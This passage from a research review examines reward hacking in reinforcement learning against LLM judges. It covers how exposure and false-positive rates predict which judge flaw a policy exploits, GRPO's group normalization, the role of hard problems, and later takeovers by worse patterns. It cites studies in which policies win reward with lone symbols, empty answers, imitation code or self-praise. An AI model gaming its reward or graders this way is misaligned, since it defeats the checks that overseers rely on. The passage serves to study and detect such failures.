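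The false-positive rate is a better guide to whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, when a pattern the policy exploited was compared with one it did not exploit, the exploited pattern had the higher exposure 97% of the time and the higher false-positive rate 94% of the time. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers gave the right order only 38% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

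A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues trained the same three versions of the policy on hard problems against each of two judges, an original model and a fine-tuned version of it. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but the policy exploited it in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

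Fine-tuning may not be the only cause of this gap, because the two judges had different prompts and only the fine-tuned one saw the question. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving out the question can sharply reduce false positives. Doing so cut Qwen2.5 72B's average false positive rate on a set of school mathematics problems from 87.6% to zero.

### Why hard problems matter

The policy exploited a judge only when it was training on hard problems. The original policy had solved these once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy problems five to seven times. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard set, and in the other five it did so on neither set. Some patterns on easy problems did not spread even though their exposures were as high as 9.4, nearly three times that of the winning pattern in the example above.

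The training algorithm, GRPO, offers an explanation, because it rescales each reward relative to those of the other answers to the same problem. If the judge accepts a fraction q of eight answers, each accepted answer gets a normalized reward of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

An exploit that is the only accepted answer in its group of eight gets 2.47. If the judge also accepts five correct answers, the exploit gets 0.54, and if the judge accepts all eight, it gets 0. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones. By this formula, a successful exploit had about 2.6 times as much effect on the hard problems as on the easy ones.

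Failed exploits lower a pattern's average reward, so training reinforces the pattern on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. Suppose the judge accepts a pattern half the time. If it accepts 20% of all answers, the pattern's average normalized reward is roughly +0.75, and the policy learns to produce it more often. If it accepts 65%, the average is roughly −0.31, and training discourages the pattern. When Lyu and colleagues added this comparison to their measure, it predicted slightly better which patterns would spread.

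The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. But research on programming tasks also suggests that difficulty matters. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs in which the policy could pass by exploiting a known loophole. Runs that moved from easy problems to hard ones reached widespread hacking earlier than many runs with other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that when the hard problems arrive together, correct answers become rare and compete less with the hack.

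Deng and colleagues also found that a starting policy with a higher hacking rate sometimes took longer to reach widespread hacking. A successful hack always earned the full reward in their tasks, so exposure differed mainly because of the starting rate. This finding does not necessarily contradict the exposure result, because Lyu and colleagues ranked several flaws within one run, while Deng and colleagues compared different policies and training setups. Exposure can help predict which flaw a policy will exploit first without reliably predicting when another policy would exploit it.

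### What exposure does not predict

Exposure is measured on the starting policy, so it can miss what happens after the first exploit. In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the policy later exploited a second pattern, always one with a higher false-positive rate than the first. At step 40 of one run, the policy began exploiting a pattern with a false-positive rate of 69%. At step 50 it began exploiting another with a rate of 86%, which had replaced the first by the end of the run.

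Group normalization also explains this. Once most answers follow the first pattern, the group's average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can become more common. The policy can therefore end up exploiting the judge's worst flaw, provided it still occasionally produces answers that do so. In another run, the policy had stopped producing such answers, and the first pattern remained dominant.

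These takeovers also make exposure less useful as a safety threshold. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92, but three of the patterns that took over later started with exposures between 0.89 and 1.46. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had taken over in a main run, the policy exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the original.

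These runs all used one small policy, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and patterns that researchers already knew about. The three control runs had no planted patterns and showed no exploitation within 300 steps. This fits the theory, but it also means that the study's results predict which planted flaw a policy will exploit and provide less evidence about flaws that a policy discovers unaided.

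Longer training might have changed the result for the controls. In the main runs, halving the exposure roughly doubled the time before exploitation. If that relationship held far outside the tested range, the policy would take about 11,000 steps to exploit a judge that accepted every pattern. Larger batches might shorten that time, but every run used 256 answers per step, so the study cannot show whether the number of rewarded answers matters or only their share of the batch.

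Policies have found such flaws without planted examples in training runs by Zhao and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes another case in which five of ten runs against an LLM judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The runs differed only in their random seed, so chance can determine whether a policy finds a flaw.

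A developer can estimate exposure from a small sample of answers. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 answers from each starting policy for each set of problems, about 5% of the number a policy writes in one training run. They audited only the 14 known patterns, but the same sample could reveal others. If people checked the answers that the judge accepted, they would see any error with a high exposure many times, even if no one had described it before.

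### Errors within reach

The selection argument assumed that a policy can find the errors in its reward. For an LLM judge that only accepts or rejects, exposure is a way to measure whether it can. A false-positive rate of 90% on some strange answer has no effect on training if the policy never writes that answer. But the flaw remains, and a few bad examples in the next round of fine-tuning may be enough to let the policy find it. In the runs with two planted patterns, the patterns made up less than 4% of the fine-tuning data.

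The policy must also be able to repeat the error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reversed the test results for a random 20% of the groups of programs that a policy wrote. This lowered the final score by only about one point, although they had too few runs to rule out a larger loss. A policy cannot learn to cause a random error, because nothing in its answer makes the error more likely.

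Errors tied to a feature of the answer are different. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word. With one word, the policy learned to write imitation code with an arbitrary result. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. With another word, the policy mostly kept reasoning correctly and added the word at the start, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy could reach both errors, but only the first rewarded behaviour that ruined the task.

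A policy can also become more likely to find an error while learning something useful. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM judge known biases, such as a bonus for self-praise or for certain words. In two of eight runs the policy never exploited the bias, which they attribute to the favoured behaviour being rare. In the other six, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to begin sooner if good answers already showed the behaviour more often than bad ones. Their explanation is that training for good answers also makes the accompanying behaviour more common, which can happen before the policy has exploited the bias.

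A policy may most easily find the judge's errors on answers that look normal. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions, without planting any flaws. A judge checked each answer against a list of requirements, and it often gave credit when an answer met only half of a requirement or implied something it should have stated. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited requirements early in training and 65% by the end. The main policy had 7 billion parameters, and policies with 14 and 32 billion showed the same pattern. A stronger judge still made these errors, but about a seventh as many.

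An error's rarity offers less protection when the reward varies continuously, as a discriminator's usually does. A judge that answers only yes or no gives zero to both an ordinary wrong answer and one that almost fools it, so the policy has to produce a working exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. A continuous score can lead the policy to the exploit in small steps, as it does with the cart. The very long answers in the experiment by Ye and colleagues may have developed this way. With a continuous reward, an audit of the starting policy's answers could therefore miss the error that matters most, unless the discriminator keeps training and corrects its scores.
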